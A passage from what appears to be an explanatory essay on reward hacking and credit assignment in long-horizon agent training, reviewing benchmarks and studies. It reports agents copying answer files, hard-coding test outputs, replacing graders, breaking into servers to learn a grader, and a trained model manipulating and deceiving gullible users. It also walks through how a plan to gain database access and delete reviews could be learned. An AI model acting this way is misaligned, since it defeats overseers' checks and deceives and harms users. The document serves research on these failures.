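At 99% reliability per step and 1,000 steps, over 20 times as many rewarded runs come from the shortcut as from honest work. With GRPO and groups of 8 runs, about 1 group in 125 would contain a shortcut and about 1 in 2,900 an honest success, so almost everything the agent learned from reward would be the shortcut. At 100 steps, honest successes outnumber shortcuts by more than 300 to 1. The two are equally common at about 690 steps.

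Here the agent comes to favor the shortcut, even though it brings no more reward than honest work, because the agent seldom finishes the task properly and the shortcut can be a single step. This differs from the break-even calculation, where a longer run made influence more advantageous.

However, the comparison depends heavily on per-step reliability. At 99.9%, honest work still wins easily at 1,000 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* observes that small gains in single-step accuracy can compound into exponential gains in how long a task a model can complete. In this example, raising reliability from 99% to 99.9% increases the task length that the agent completes half the time from 69 steps to 693. A developer who trains a model on tasks it can already sometimes do is therefore in a much better position than one who starts with tasks far beyond it.

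Real errors aren't independent either. In *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) chained school mathematics problems together so that each answer fed into the next. Their model solved 82.8% of single problems. If its errors were independent, it would have solved 68.5% of chains of two and 56.8% of chains of three, but it solved 35.1% and 20.1%. Keeping track of earlier results is a separate skill, so honest success fell faster with length than the simple formula predicts. But an agent that can rerun its program and correct its mistakes will do better than the formula. Some shortcuts also become harder as tasks grow, for instance if the agent has to finish most of the work before it can reach the tests.

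### Predicting the reward before it arrives

One remedy is to train a second network, the critic, to predict the final reward from the situation so far. Its prediction for state $s$ is the value $V(s)$. The credit for an action can then depend on how the prediction changed:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

If the critic estimates the shop agent's chance of success at 50% before it gets database access and 54% afterward, the request for access gets credit of +0.04, wherever it falls in the run. Training can also move each of the critic's predictions toward the next one, instead of relying entirely on final results. This technique, called bootstrapping, passes information about the reward backward one step at a time. It assumes that the later prediction is better, and any errors in that prediction are passed backward too.

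Generalized advantage estimation lets a developer choose how far to rely on the critic. It adds up the changes that follow an action, giving less weight to later ones:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

At $\lambda = 0$, the estimate uses only the first change in prediction, which makes it the least noisy but the most dependent on the critic. At $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel and leave the final reward minus $V(s_t)$. The estimate then no longer depends on the critic being right, but it has the noise of a full run. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and $\gamma = 1$, a change in prediction 10 steps after an action has a weight of 0.60, and one 100 steps after it has a weight of 0.006. For an agent that takes thousands of actions, the final reward would therefore affect the early actions almost entirely through the critic.

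A critic is hardest to train when it would be most useful. Zheng and colleagues tested this with Sudoku puzzles that had 5, 10 or 15 empty cells. The agent could fill at most one cell per turn and got a reward only for a complete solution. They compared GRPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which uses a critic, and with their own method. Their method makes small random changes to the whole network and keeps more of the changes that score well.

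| Puzzles solved | 5 cells | 10 cells | 15 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64% | 31% | 10% |
| PPO, with a critic | 91% | 56% | 0% |
| GRPO, no critic | 85% | 68% | 41% |
| Random changes to the network | 90% | 63% | 53% |

PPO did best on the shortest puzzles but destroyed the model's ability to solve the longest. Zheng and colleagues report that the critic failed to learn a reliable signal on the longest puzzles. The experiment used one small model, 32 training puzzles for each length, and 32 test puzzles, so it shows that a critic can fail, but not that 15 steps is a general limit. The method that did best at 15 cells does not assign credit to separate actions. That method would also strengthen any change to the network that made the agent better at exploiting its evaluator.

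*An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) notes that lowering the discount factor isn't feasible when rewards are sparse and the task is long, because the only reward fades before it reaches the early actions. Raising the discount factor lets errors accumulate in the critic's predictions.

*RUDDER* (2018) took a different approach, which influenced later work on delayed rewards. It trains a network to predict a run's total reward and then splits that prediction into contributions from each action, as *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) explains. An action that makes the predicted total jump gets its share immediately. In one set of tests, RUDDER's learning time hardly changed as the delay grew from 10 steps to 35. Learning from complete runs without redistributing the reward took about 3 times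 as long as RUDDER at a delay of 10 steps and 13 times as long at 35. Q-learning, which uses bootstrapping, took about 19 times as long at 10 steps and 100 times as long at 35.

The redistribution is only as accurate as the predictor. If database access usually comes before high ratings, the predictor may credit the request for access even if that request didn't cause the ratings.

### Credit for single turns

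Researchers now often assign credit to an agent's individual turns, each of which may contain a search, a command or an edit. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) describes several such methods. GiGPO, for example, compares the actions an agent took from the same state in different runs, so it needs states that recur. Other methods need a signal from running the code, or another model to act as a judge.

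Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, use the correct answer, which the developer knows during training. After each turn, a frozen copy of the original model estimates how likely that answer is, given everything the agent has found so far. Let $d_k$ be the remaining gap after $k$ turns, measured as the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens plus a small constant. The next turn gets credit of

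$$\delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

A search that halves the gap earns $\log 2$, or about 0.69, even if the agent later draws the wrong conclusion and fails. A search that leaves the gap unchanged earns zero. The credits for a whole run add up to $\log(d_0/d_T)$, so the agent can't raise the total by padding the run with extra searches.

However, a search may return only a link, with the useful evidence appearing a turn later when the agent opens it. Tao and colleagues therefore spread credit over a few turns, which gives up the exact guarantee about padding, and add the usual GRPO advantage for the final answer. On BrowseComp-Plus, which tests difficult searches over a fixed collection of documents, training raised one model's score from 7.2 to 35.6 and a larger model's from 8.4 to 42.6. These gains are relative to untrained models, so they include whatever training on the final answer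 alone would have achieved.

The method needs a known answer. Nobody has one for how to run a shop for a year.

There is also a limit on what anyone can learn from records of past runs. Zhang proves this with an example, restated here with a server. Half the time, the server has a fault that doesn't appear in the log. The agent restarts the server exactly when the fault is present, and every run succeeds. The log is equally consistent with a world in which restarting is always safe and leaving the server alone sometimes fails, and one in which leaving it alone is always safe and restarting sometimes fails. No calculation on the log can determine whether restarting deserves positive or negative credit.

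To find out, a developer could restore the server to its exact state before the decision and try the other action. Zhang shows that such comparisons give an unbiased estimate if everything else follows the same rules in both branches. A developer can do this with a software sandbox, but can't reset a shop's customers to how they were in January.

Despite this work, every action in a run still usually gets equal credit. Yang and colleagues find that nearly all methods for language models use the full return of a run, and that bootstrapping is largely unexplored.

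### Starting with shorter tasks

Developers can also make success more common by starting with short tasks and lengthening them. An agent with a 50% chance of completing each of ten steps rarely finishes the whole task, but once it has mastered the first nine, it succeeds in about half its runs.

In a simplified model, Motwani and colleagues prove that the update's signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to the number of runs times the probability of success. The number of runs needed per update therefore grows exponentially with task length when training directly on the full task. It grows only linearly with a curriculum that adds one step at a time, or with a reward for every correct step.

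They tested this on the chained mathematics problems, rewarding only the final answer. One chain starts with a babysitter's pay for 50 minutes' work. That answer sets the price of a wallet, and the money still needed to buy the wallet sets the length of a letter. They trained a small model on single problems, then chains of two, and so on up to five. Its accuracy on five-problem chains rose from 3.6% to 9.8%. Training only on five-problem chains with the same amount of computing lowered accuracy to 1.5%, and training on a random mixture of lengths lowered it to zero. The curriculum also raised accuracy on six-problem chains, which were not in the training data, from zero to 3.5%.

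*KLong* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents by gradually extending the time limit during training. Because such methods save so much compute, *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* doubts that one can estimate the compute needed to train on long tasks simply by scaling it up with task length.

A curriculum assumes that the long task has shorter versions with their own outcomes, and that skills learned on them carry over to the full task. Chained mathematics problems satisfy this assumption by design. It is less clear that 52 one-week runs would teach an agent to manage a shop's reputation over a year.

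These experiments don't show how much of the difficulty comes from length itself, because longer tasks usually also require harder reasoning. Kim, Cho and colleagues separated the two in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026, accepted at the ICML machine-learning conference) by building tasks with identical decision rules and reasoning that differed only in how many actions the agent needed to succeed. Greater length alone made training severely unstable. They attribute this to credit assignment and to exploration, meaning that the agent rarely reached a success it could learn from.

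They then reduced the number of decisions by either letting the agent use larger actions that bundled several steps or dividing the goal into subgoals. Both changes made training more stable and improved results on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour, and web navigation. Agents trained this way could often handle longer versions of the tasks without further training.

Skill on short tasks may not transfer to much longer ones. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a small model trained on correct examples of four-step tasks completed all tasks of that length, but only 25% of eight-step tasks and none with sixteen steps. Its accuracy on the last four steps of the eight-step tasks was only 69%, even when every earlier action was correct. At that accuracy, it would get all four right 22% of the time, close to the observed 25%. The model learned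 by imitation, not reinforcement, so this result doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues.

### How training could learn a manipulative plan

Sparse rewards also make a long manipulative plan hard to learn, but not as hard as its length suggests, because the model doesn't have to learn all the steps at once.

Suppose the shop agent passes if its ratings reach a target, which normally happens half the time. It asks for database access in 2% of its runs. In a tenth of those, it later deletes bad reviews, which raises its chance of passing to 90%. On average, asking for access raises the chance of passing by only 4 percentage points. As a rough guide, an effect can be distinguished from random noise when it is twice its standard error. Detecting the effect of the request would take about 625 runs that include it, or about 31,000 runs in all.

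The deletion raises the chance of passing by 40 points, so its effect would stand out after only about 6 occurrences, or 3,000 runs. Once the agent deletes reviews whenever it has access, the request also raises the chance of passing by 40 points, and its effect would stand out after about 300 more runs. The agent can therefore learn the plan backward, starting with the step closest to the reward, about ten times faster than the first estimate implies. Real training makes many small updates instead of one statistical test, so these numbers indicate only relative difficulty. They also depend on the agent sometimes deleting reviews before training has taught it to.

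Better credit assignment helps the agent learn such a hack faster. A good critic would raise its prediction of reward as soon as the agent got access and immediately credit the request for access. That prediction would be correct, because access does make reward more likely. A curriculum could have a similar effect if deleting reviews raised reward in one-week runs, because the agent would carry the habit into longer ones. Bundling actions could turn a multi-step hack into a single step, for example if one script both obtained access and deleted the reviews.

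The same improvements also make honest work easier to learn. This effect could matter more for an agent that finishes a 1,000-step task 4 times in 100,000 attempts, because honest successes would no longer be so rare compared with shortcuts. Which effect is larger depends on how often the agent already tries each strategy and how much reward each one earns.

### Intermediate rewards as new targets

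A developer could instead reward good steps directly, but the agent can exploit those scores too, as the boat that circled for points did.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys models that score individual steps of reasoning. These are often better than models that score only the final result at choosing among finished solutions or guiding a search. Their advantage is less clear during reinforcement learning, where rewards for the final result can work better and step scores may lead to severe reward hacking. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noisier step scores, possibly because there are too few human labels for individual steps.

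Some step scores are still estimates of the outcome. If the shop's success depends on a database the agent can edit, a model that estimates eventual success would score the request for access highly. A model that scores the request on its merits might not, which is why some safety proposals rely on approving individual steps.

*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that in the step-by-step version of GRPO, each token's advantage is the sum of the normalized rewards for the steps that follow. A step that receives no reward itself but raises the scores of five later steps therefore gets credit for all five.

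Rewards based on changes in a single running estimate, like those in TRACE, limit one kind of abuse, because an agent gains nothing overall by moving away from the goal and back. They don't stop an agent from raising the estimate without making progress. For example, an agent that includes guesses at the answer in its searches might make the correct answer look more likely without finding any evidence for it.

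If the shop's owner replaces the annual reward with twelve monthly ones, each based on that month's ratings, the agent gets useful feedback on its honest work by the end of January. Its first reward for deleting reviews also comes eleven months sooner. Far fewer actions precede that reward, so it is easier to identify, through training, the request that made the deletion possible.

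## Does reward hacking increase with task length?

Benchmarks from 2026 generally show more reward hacking on longer tasks. But in each one, something else changes along with length, such as how hard the task is or how much of the grading the agent can see, so these results don't show that length itself is the cause.

Reward hacking could increase with task length because longer runs offer more opportunities to cheat and make honest success rarer. A test suite may also cover a smaller share of a large program than of a small one, so a flawed program can pass even if the model didn't try to cheat.

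### Chains of tasks

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compares lengths directly by having 13 language models work through chains of one to seven tasks. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and all date from 2025 or earlier. The four families of tasks were building a data pipeline, investigating server logs, speeding up a program, and reconstructing a dataset from fragments. Within a chain, later steps need the output of earlier ones. In a data-pipeline chain, for example, the first step is to clean raw records, and later steps use those records to train and evaluate a model.

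Thaman gave the agents a command line and Python, and didn't mention cheating or monitoring in the instructions. Software logged every command and flagged a run if the agent did something suspicious, such as reading the grader's files or inventing the output of a step it had skipped. In one run, o3 found a file of precomputed answers and copied them in two tool calls, while doing the task honestly takes about eight. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and judged three to be false alarms.

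Exploit rates were low in chains of one or two steps, rose moderately through four steps, jumped to an average of 8.1% at five, and then leveled off or fell slightly.

Longer chains would be flagged more often even if length had no effect on how an agent behaves at each step, because a single exploit flags the whole chain. With a constant 1.7% chance of an exploit per step, about 6.5% of four-step chains would be flagged, 8.1% of five-step chains and 11% of seven-step chains. That is a steady climb with no jump, so something else seems to change at step 5.

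Thaman's explanation is that hidden grading begins at step 5, when the grader starts to use data that the agent can't see. In the first four steps, an agent can usually check its own output, for example by comparing a file with the required format. An agent that can't tell whether its work is good enough may be more likely to fake it.

This explanation doesn't fit everything Thaman describes. In the family where agents speed up a program, the grader already uses hidden tests at step 3, but the jump still comes at step 5. Chains of much simpler tasks, such as validating dates or comparing version numbers, showed a similar trend at lower rates, averaging 2.3% at length 5. Those tasks don't switch to hidden data partway through, so hidden grading is probably not the only reason rates rise.

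The jump also rests on very few cases. Thaman ran five chains of each length for each model, or 65 chains per length, so a rate of 8.1% corresponds to about five chains. Two or three fewer exploits would have made the jump look much smaller. With more runs, comparing step 5 done alone with step 5 at the end of a chain would show how much of the increase comes from the step and how much from the chain.

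### Larger programs

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures task length by the size of the program an agent has to write. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for a common data format, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. Hidden tests check whether the features work together. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test combines them in one query.

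Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

where each $s$ is the share of tests passed. A program that passes every visible test and 60% of the hidden ones has a gap of 40 percentage points.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests regardless of program size, but the gap grew with program size. The gap's 90th percentile, the value that one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. The worst gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000. Individual tasks varied a lot around this trend, and program size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation ($R^2 = 0.21$).

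Larger programs differed from smaller ones in another way, because the number of visible tests didn't grow with them.

| Size of reference solution | Tasks | Average lines | Average visible tests | Visible tests per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 9 | 5,100 | 53 | 10.4 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13 | 13,800 | 66 | 4.8 |
| Over 25,000 lines | 8 | 45,600 | 54 | 1.2 |

The largest programs had about a ninth as many visible tests per line as the smallest. An agent guided only by those tests would leave more of a large program unchecked, even if it had no tendency to cheat. Zhao and colleagues make the related point that the number of ways features can interact grows much faster than the number of tests for single features.

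Agents also had less time per line on the larger programs. Each coding step was limited to 10 minutes, or 20 for compilers, and a complete search typically took two to four hours. The kernel's reference solution is more than 70 times as long as the parser's, so a rushed and incomplete kernel would not be surprising.

### Hacking or unfinished work?

The gap shows that a program is worse than its visible score suggests, but not whether the agent exploited the tests or just did the job badly. SpecBench contains examples of both.

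On one compiler task, OpenAI's coding agent Codex stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table and looked them up instead of compiling anything. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Codex had earlier written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the software running the search selected the table because it kept whichever program scored best on the visible tests. Training on outcome rewards has the same weakness, since it also favors whatever scores best on the measured outcome.

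The gaps between visible and hidden test results mostly came from ordinary programming mistakes. On a database task, for example, agents often wrote separate code for each feature, with no shared record of which columns belonged to which table. One such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues don't regard this as deliberate hacking. When they sorted the programs by type of failure, features that failed to work together were much more common than deliberate exploits, which were rare.

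Stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test scores, because they did about as well as weaker models on the visible tests but better on the hidden ones. We would expect this if the gap mostly measures programming skill rather than willingness to exploit tests, because there is no obvious reason for a gap caused by that willingness to shrink as models improve.

Other benchmarks give different results on the effect of capability. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists two studies in which more capable models generally hacked more, though one found an exception for GPT models and the other for Claude models. In one of these studies, ImpossibleBench, the tests contradict the instructions, so a program can pass only by cheating. Unfinished work can't produce a passing score there, which may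 help explain why its results differ from SpecBench's.

Zhao and colleagues also showed the agents more tests, including some that combined features. This should have closed the gap if agents had left features disconnected only because nothing rewarded connecting them. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but it grew by 25 points on the C compiler task and hardly changed on several others. Agents apparently lacked a reason to connect the features in some cases and the ability to do so in others.

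A separate analysis comes closer to isolating the effect of run length by tracking the gap as an agent spends more steps improving the same program. Extra steps didn't eliminate the gap. For Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, the typical gap started fairly small and increased later in the search, and the most severe gaps often grew too. The task and its tests stayed the same, so program size can't explain this increase. A longer search gives an agent more time to fit the program to the visible tests as well as to fix real problems.

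The 27-point trend is therefore better evidence that test scores become misleading as programs grow than that agents cheat more often. This is still a serious problem for training, because a reward based on the visible tests would reinforce the disconnected database as strongly as a working one.

### Harder without being longer

Thaman also wrote a hard version of each task, with 2 to 10 times as much data, tighter time and memory limits, and more hidden checks. The available shortcuts stayed the same, but all 13 models exploited the hard versions more often.

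| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be statistically significant on their own, but the pattern across all 13 models is unlikely to be due to chance. A model that never cheats on an easy benchmark may still cheat on harder work.

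These hard tasks were also longer. The median honest solution took 23 tool calls, compared with 12 for the standard version. The average exploit rate across the 13 models rose by about the same proportion, from 4.6% to 9.2%. This could reflect a roughly constant chance of cheating per action, with no separate effect of difficulty. It could equally reflect the greater difficulty or the tighter limits, since length, difficulty and limits all changed together.

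An experiment with simple games separates difficulty from length somewhat better. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, gave agents a small file system alongside each game and planted shortcuts in it, such as a hidden file containing the solution. Because they knew where the shortcuts were, software could record every use without a person or another model having to judge the agent's intentions.

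They tested five models on three games at five levels of difficulty, with 10 runs for each combination. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, they added disks. This makes the game much longer, because $n$ disks need at least $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 7 for 3 disks and 63 for 6. In the word-guessing game Wordle, they allowed fewer guesses, which makes the game harder but shorter. Hacking increased with difficulty for most models and games, including Wordle. So difficulty can increase hacking even when the game allows fewer moves, although the number of actions an agent can take in the file system is still unlimited.

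*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) applied the same method to 89 programming and command-line tasks. The reference solution and the grading tests were in a folder the agent could open, with a note explaining what it contained. The paper grouped the tasks by how long models took to solve them honestly: 40 took up to 5 minutes, 27 took 5 to 15 minutes, and 22 took longer or were not solved by any model. Agents opened the folder more often in the slower groups.

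Solve time is close to a direct measure of task length, but here it is also the measure of difficulty, so length and difficulty can't be separated. The average across models also depends heavily on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which hacked in 52 of its 87 runs, while the other four models together hacked in 61 of 347. The agents in these runs had received a general warning not to exploit vulnerabilities.

That warning reduced hacking by GPT-5.6 Sol from 34.5% of runs to 15.9%, but increased it for Gemini 3.1 Pro from 47.7% to 59.8%. Changing one or two sentences in the instructions can therefore alter the hacking rate by more than most of the differences between standard and hard tasks in Thaman's benchmark.

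*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) suggests that difficulty matters because agents often turn to shortcuts when they are stuck. Gui asked nine models to make 20 bug fixes and other changes from three large open-source projects, after removing every copy of the real solution. Nearly every model searched for the solution anyway. These searches were rare on the easier problems and typically began after an honest attempt had stalled. The sample is small, with three runs per model on each task. Long tasks give agents more chances to get stuck, but agents can get stuck and take shortcuts on short tasks too.

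### Tasks that take days or weeks

The tasks in *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) are much longer. The benchmark has 20 projects, such as writing a C compiler or building a working copy of the chat application Slack, which would take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. The agents had 2 to 10 hours. Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and agent software five times on each project, for a total of 1,300 runs. Every combination succeeded in fewer than 30% of its runs.

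A language model reviewed the record of every run for signs of cheating. Agents tried to cheat at least once in 13.8% of runs, and in 10.2% they submitted work containing a clear attempt to bypass the grader. None of those 132 submissions earned any reward, because the benchmark's defenses caught them all. However, the review could detect only cheating that was visible in the record, so an exploit that both the grader and the reviewer missed would have counted as an honest success.

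Comparing the 13.8% with rates from shorter benchmarks doesn't isolate the effect of task length. In the terminal tasks, most of which take minutes, agents without a warning opened the forbidden folder in 23% to 48% of runs, depending on the model. But that folder contained answers planted for them to find, and the two benchmarks also used different models and definitions of reward hacking.

Differences between models within SWE-Marathon are more informative. GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26.0% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22.0%, together accounting for 96 of the 132 submitted bypasses. Claude Opus 4.7 submitted one in 0.5% of its runs, and MiniMax M2.7 in none. All of these models worked on the same long projects, so length alone was not enough to make an agent cheat.

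The rate of hacking also depended on the type of project. Desai and colleagues examined failed runs on 10 of the projects. Hacking played a part in 25 of 61 failures on a project to write a tool that analyzes Java code, and in 19 of 70 on the C compiler. It played no part in the 61 failures on a project to match up two networks of proteins, even though a typical failed run on that project used 19.5 million tokens, more than twice the median for the whole benchmark. The first two projects require a program that behaves like an existing one, which gives an agent something to copy. The protein score depends mostly on a formula for structural similarity, which leaves less to copy.

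Runs with an attempted exploit also used only 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest runs on the same project. This resembles the earlier example, in which a shortcut works for tasks of any length while honest success becomes rare as tasks get longer. Some exploits were complex, though, and several took 30 to 40 steps or more.

METR is the testing organization that caught o3 replacing a grading function. Its test suite contains over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to an entire day, according to Transformer's news article *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR uses the suite to estimate a model's 50% time horizon, the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

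METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the runs in which it detected cheating.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
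| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement, but they give some evidence about which tasks the cheating happened on. When METR left out the cheating runs, it had no data for several of the informative long tasks, so GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated in every otherwise usable run on those tasks. The very high estimate in the last row also suggests that many of the cheating runs were on fairly long tasks, because successes on tasks of a few minutes would raise it very little.

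METR's summary does not give cheating rates by task length, so the model may have cheated on many of the short tasks as well. METR also notes that the wording of task instructions, which may differ between short and long tasks, can affect how often models cheat.

### Closing off shortcuts

Thaman reran the benchmark with better defenses, including removing files that revealed answers, checking each step, randomizing the names of intermediate files, and protecting the grader from changes. Together they reduced the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. The most effective single measure, protecting the grader and checking submissions more strictly, reduced it only to 3.8%, so the measures seem to block different shortcuts.

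The success rate hardly changed, falling from 83.2% to 82.8%. It should have fallen further if agents had depended on shortcuts to complete their tasks. Most of them could apparently do the work legitimately when the shortcut was gone.

Exploits fell partly because an agent can't read a file that is no longer there, so the fall doesn't show that agents had become less inclined to cheat. In Gui's experiment, agents searched for a solution even though there was none to find. Agents also attempted bypasses in SWE-Marathon, where the defenses prevented every detected bypass from earning reward.

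An attempt at reward hacking affects training mainly if it earns reward. If every shortcut in a training environment fails, training should not reinforce any of them, however long the task. Blocking every shortcut is harder in long tasks because they usually involve more files, tools and tests to protect. Desai and colleagues had other agents search their projects for exploits before release, and fixed 12 that the agents found.

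### When hacking starts and whether it recurs

An exploit rate per run doesn't show whether an agent cheats immediately or only after hours of work. If shortcuts take time to find, longer runs should contain more hacking even if the agent's willingness to cheat stays the same.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth and colleagues) tested whether reward hacking increases with task length by having agents play 10 games of Wordle in a row while remembering the earlier games. Three models were run 20 times each. The first hack often came only after several games, once the model had won some and lost others. After its first hack, a model almost always hacked again.

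The length of a run therefore matters. Suppose an agent finds the solution file in the fourth game of a ten-game run and uses it in every game from then on. It hacks in seven of the ten games, but a three-game run would have shown no hacking.

High rates of repetition don't by themselves show that one hack leads to another. Suppose an agent hacks in 80% of its games in half the runs and never hacks in the other half. The overall rate is 40%, but the rate after a first hack is 80%, even though the first hack had no effect on what followed. But in that case the first hack would usually come in the first game. The late start that Roth and colleagues observed fits better with an agent that discovers a shortcut and then keeps using it. Two other models never hacked in this setup, so repeated opportunities don't always lead to hacking.

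Roth and colleagues found the opposite timing in the terminal tasks, where half of the first hacks occurred in the first quarter of the run and most occurred in the first half. An agent that starts by looking through its working directory soon sees the folder with the solutions, whereas in the games the shortcut was harder to notice and each game was easy enough to attempt without it.

In SWE-Marathon, one agent began attacking the grader after about 25 steps, after concluding that it couldn't complete the task honestly. Another began at around step 1,500, after substantial honest work. An agent can thus take an obvious shortcut in a short run, while a longer run gives it time to look for a less obvious one or to give up on the honest approach. This supports the premise that longer runs offer more openings, but also suggests that the number of openings per step isn't constant.

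### What the comparisons leave fixed

The next table shows what changed in each comparison.

| Comparison | Task length | Difficulty | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thaman's chains | Varied from 1 to 7 steps | Later steps differ from earlier ones | Uses hidden data from step 5 in every family |
| Thaman's hard tasks | About twice as many tool calls | Increased | More hidden checks |
| SpecBench programs | Varied from 1,500 to 110,000 lines | Tends to rise with length | Fewer visible tests per line |
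| Tower of Hanoi with more disks | Increased | Increased | Unchanged |
| Wordle with fewer guesses | Fewer moves | Increased | Unchanged |
| Terminal tasks by solve time | Varied | Varied with length | Differs by task |
| SWE-Marathon projects | All very long | All hard | Differs by project |

Wordle is the only case in which length and difficulty clearly move in opposite directions, and hacking was more common when the task was harder, even though it was shorter. No comparison in the table increases length while keeping both difficulty and grading the same. A test could do this by giving an agent many independent, equally difficult tasks in a single run, grading them all the same way, and recording whether the agent becomes more likely to cheat on later tasks. The 10-game Wordle runs come close to this design, and hacking did become more common in later games.

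None of these experiments varies the optimization horizon, because they all test models that have already been trained. A high exploit rate on long tasks shows how a model behaves when it has more to do, but not whether training on distant rewards caused that behavior. The model could have learned to exploit tests on short tasks during training and then done the same on long ones.

Thaman does compare two models with the same architecture and initial training, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples of good responses and R1-Zero with reinforcement learning. V3 exploited 0.6% of tasks and R1-Zero 13.9%, with a similar difference in all four task families. Their success rates were fairly close, at 77.8% and 81.2%, so a large difference in ability is unlikely to explain the result.

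This suggests that reinforcement learning can increase reward hacking, but the two models differ in more than their use of reinforcement learning. R1-Zero may cheat more partly because it was not trained on the examples of good behavior that V3 received. Anthropic also used reinforcement learning, among other methods, to train Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and neither model exploited any of the standard tasks. Thaman therefore describes the comparison as strong evidence of an association, not as a test of reinforcement learning alone.

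The comparison is even weaker evidence about the optimization horizon, because Thaman didn't vary how far back training carried a reward. To test the horizon's effect, a developer would have to train copies of one model on the same tasks with the same evaluator and change only the horizon, as Farquhar and colleagues did on a small scale in their camera grid world. If longer horizons encourage agents to influence their evaluators, the copies trained with longer horizons should use more multi-step hacks, while single-step hacks such as copying a stored answer should be about equally common in all the copies. The benchmarks mostly record single-step hacks, such as reading a solution file or memorizing the visible tests.

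## Have trained models influenced the people and systems that judge them?

In experiments, models have learned to flatter and deceive the simulated people who rate them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers, apparently mainly to learn how an automated grader worked. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded some smaller break-ins. These cases show that models sometimes try to influence their evaluators, but they don't show that long training horizons caused this behavior.

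### Simulated users

Developers can collect thumbs-up ratings from users for free, and a chatbot that gets more of them is probably good for business. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested what a model learns from such ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained model, and used language models to simulate the users. In each round they trained the model toward the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones, then collected new conversations with the updated model.

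| Type of conversation | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user is tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence | Encourage it |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | Claim success, ignore the error, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | The user is unsure about a harmful action, and gives higher ratings after taking it | Leave out the risks so that the user goes ahead |
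| Politics | The user's question reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Before training, the model behaved well in nearly all of these conversations, apart from some bad advice. The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as it continued. Williams and colleagues attribute this to the ratings rather than the training algorithm, and preliminary tests with another algorithm gave similar results.

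At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies, which is unrealistic for the therapy conversations because many people would rate honest advice higher. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some users "gameable", meaning they could approve of harmful replies, and gave the model notes about each user's character. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to pick them out and behaved normally with everyone else. In one pair of conversations, a chef admits to shouting at his staff and his wife. The model suggested exploring the causes of his anger when the notes described him as independent. When they described him as gullible, it told him that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

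In follow-up experiments where half the users were gameable, the model could also learn to identify them without such obvious notes, using small differences in their first messages or how they responded later in the conversation.

Manipulation is hard to notice when a model targets only gameable users. If 2% of users were gameable, a developer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no gameable user. Standard benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) didn't reveal the manipulation either, because the model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as before training.

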